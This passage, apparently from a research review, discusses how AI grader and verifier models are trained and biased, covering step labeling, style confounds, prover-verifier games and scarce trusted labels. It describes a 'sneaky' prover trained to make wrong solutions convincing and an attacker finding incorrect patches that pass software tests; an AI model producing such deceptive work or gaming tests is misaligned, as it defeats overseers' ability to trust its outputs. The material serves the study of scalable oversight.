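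Independent step labels do not use completers at all. *ScalePRM* (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each problem and a 32-billion-parameter model judge every step without seeing the correct answer. The earlier comparison of graders trained on rollouts with graders trained on a model's judgments supports this approach, as does the consensus filter that combines the two. But a model that reads the steps can also pick up the style of the model that wrote them, so this approach may replace one kind of policy-relativity with the other.

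In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one model proposes possible errors in a solution, and a second, the validator, decides whether each error is serious enough to reject the solution. The validator learns from labeled errors, and its input has the same form no matter who wrote the solution. Because it judges specific claims, the validator probably relies less on a general impression of the author, though it still sees the whole solution.

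The best evidence for matching authors by skill is the earlier result that pairs of videos from a single generator made a reward model much better at recognizing shuffled videos. There is also good evidence for hiding authorship from monitors, since moving GPT-5's patches to a new conversation restored its ability to rank them. To reduce the influence of style, *DynaCF* rewrites answers during training without changing their meaning, measures how much the reward model's preference shifts, and gives less weight to pairs with large shifts. It reports more robust preference judgments, but giving a pair less weight doesn't remove the style from answers the reward model scores later.

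Evidence on artificial errors is less encouraging. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, followed by a correction. The models did not learn to correct themselves, and more elaborate ways of placing the errors didn't help. This result is a reason to test evaluators on natural errors, though planted errors may still be useful for training them, since the models in this study were solvers. No study described here trained a checker on errors planted in strong writers' solutions and then tested it on the errors those writers make naturally.

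Fresh data can introduce a new problem if it comes from many versions of the solver. *Critique to Verify* (2025), for example, trains a verifier on attempts recorded throughout a solver's training. Later versions are usually right more often, so their style can become a sign of correctness, as in the pooled table. The developer can prevent this by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each version.

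*RLAnything* (2026) trains the actor and its reward model together. It measures separately how well the reward model judges a step's quality and how well it predicts the step's effect on the final outcome. Separate measurements are useful when the evaluator is changing, because a single accuracy figure could improve while step judgments got worse.

### Prover-verifier games

A *prover-verifier game* combines several of these changes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, developed a version at OpenAI for grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. (This prover writes complete solutions and is different from the one Setlur and colleagues use to measure progress.)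 Training alternates between two stages.

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from those of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the new verifier in both roles.

The same model writes both the convincing right solutions and the convincing wrong ones, so the verifier can't use the model's general skill to distinguish them. Kirchner and colleagues also balanced the solutions from each round's prover so that half were right and half were wrong, which meant that recognizing whether a solution came from an early or late prover didn't help the verifier either.

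Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. To check that the verifier hadn't merely benefited from a more accurate prover, Kirchner and colleagues had the verifier pick the best from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, and its picks still improved. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the result for the sneaky prover came from a pilot study with design flaws.

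The verifier can still learn to tell the helpful and sneaky roles apart by their style instead of judging correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is why, when they used a different reward, the sneaky prover didn't consistently need more training in later rounds. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

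The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get right answers. Kim and Lee (2026) avoid this loss in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by first training a solver, then training a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in an easily checked form. On a set of grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

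### When nobody knows which answers are right

Nearly all of these tests and changes require someone to know which work is correct. The author swap is a partial exception, since it can show that a label changes a score, but a developer who doesn't know which answers are right can't tell whether the change made the score more accurate. Prover-verifier games need known answers to train the verifier and to reward the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest, but did not test, that training on checkable problems might carry over to others.

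Trusted labels are scarcest, and small labeling mistakes do the most damage, where the actor is more capable than the evaluator. Suppose an actor is right 99% of the time and human reviewers mislabel 5% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewers will mark about 59 as wrong, but about 50 of those will be right. A perfect evaluator would give high scores to 84% of the answers marked wrong, so it would appear to miss most errors. If the actor were right 90% of the time, the same reviewers would mark 140 answers as wrong, and only about a third of those would be right.

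A stronger model can sometimes supply the labels. For computer tasks, *RLAnything* labels the steps of an 8-billion-parameter actor by majority vote over eight evaluations from a 32-billion-parameter model. Developers of the most capable actor have no stronger model to use. Combining several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. A better checker may not help much either. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o improved the selection of strong writers' answers only slightly more than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

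Programs can provide labels without being more capable than the actor, but they check only what someone has specified. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

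Planting an error in a solution already known to be right gives a trusted label with little effort, since the developer knows where the error is. But an evaluator's success at finding planted errors may be weak evidence that it can find the errors a more capable actor makes naturally. Experts could instead judge specific proposed errors, which produces the kind of label used to train the validator in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. This could make better use of their time, because judging one claim is usually easier than checking a whole solution. However, experts can't label an error that nobody has proposed, and a capable actor's subtlest errors are the least likely to be proposed.
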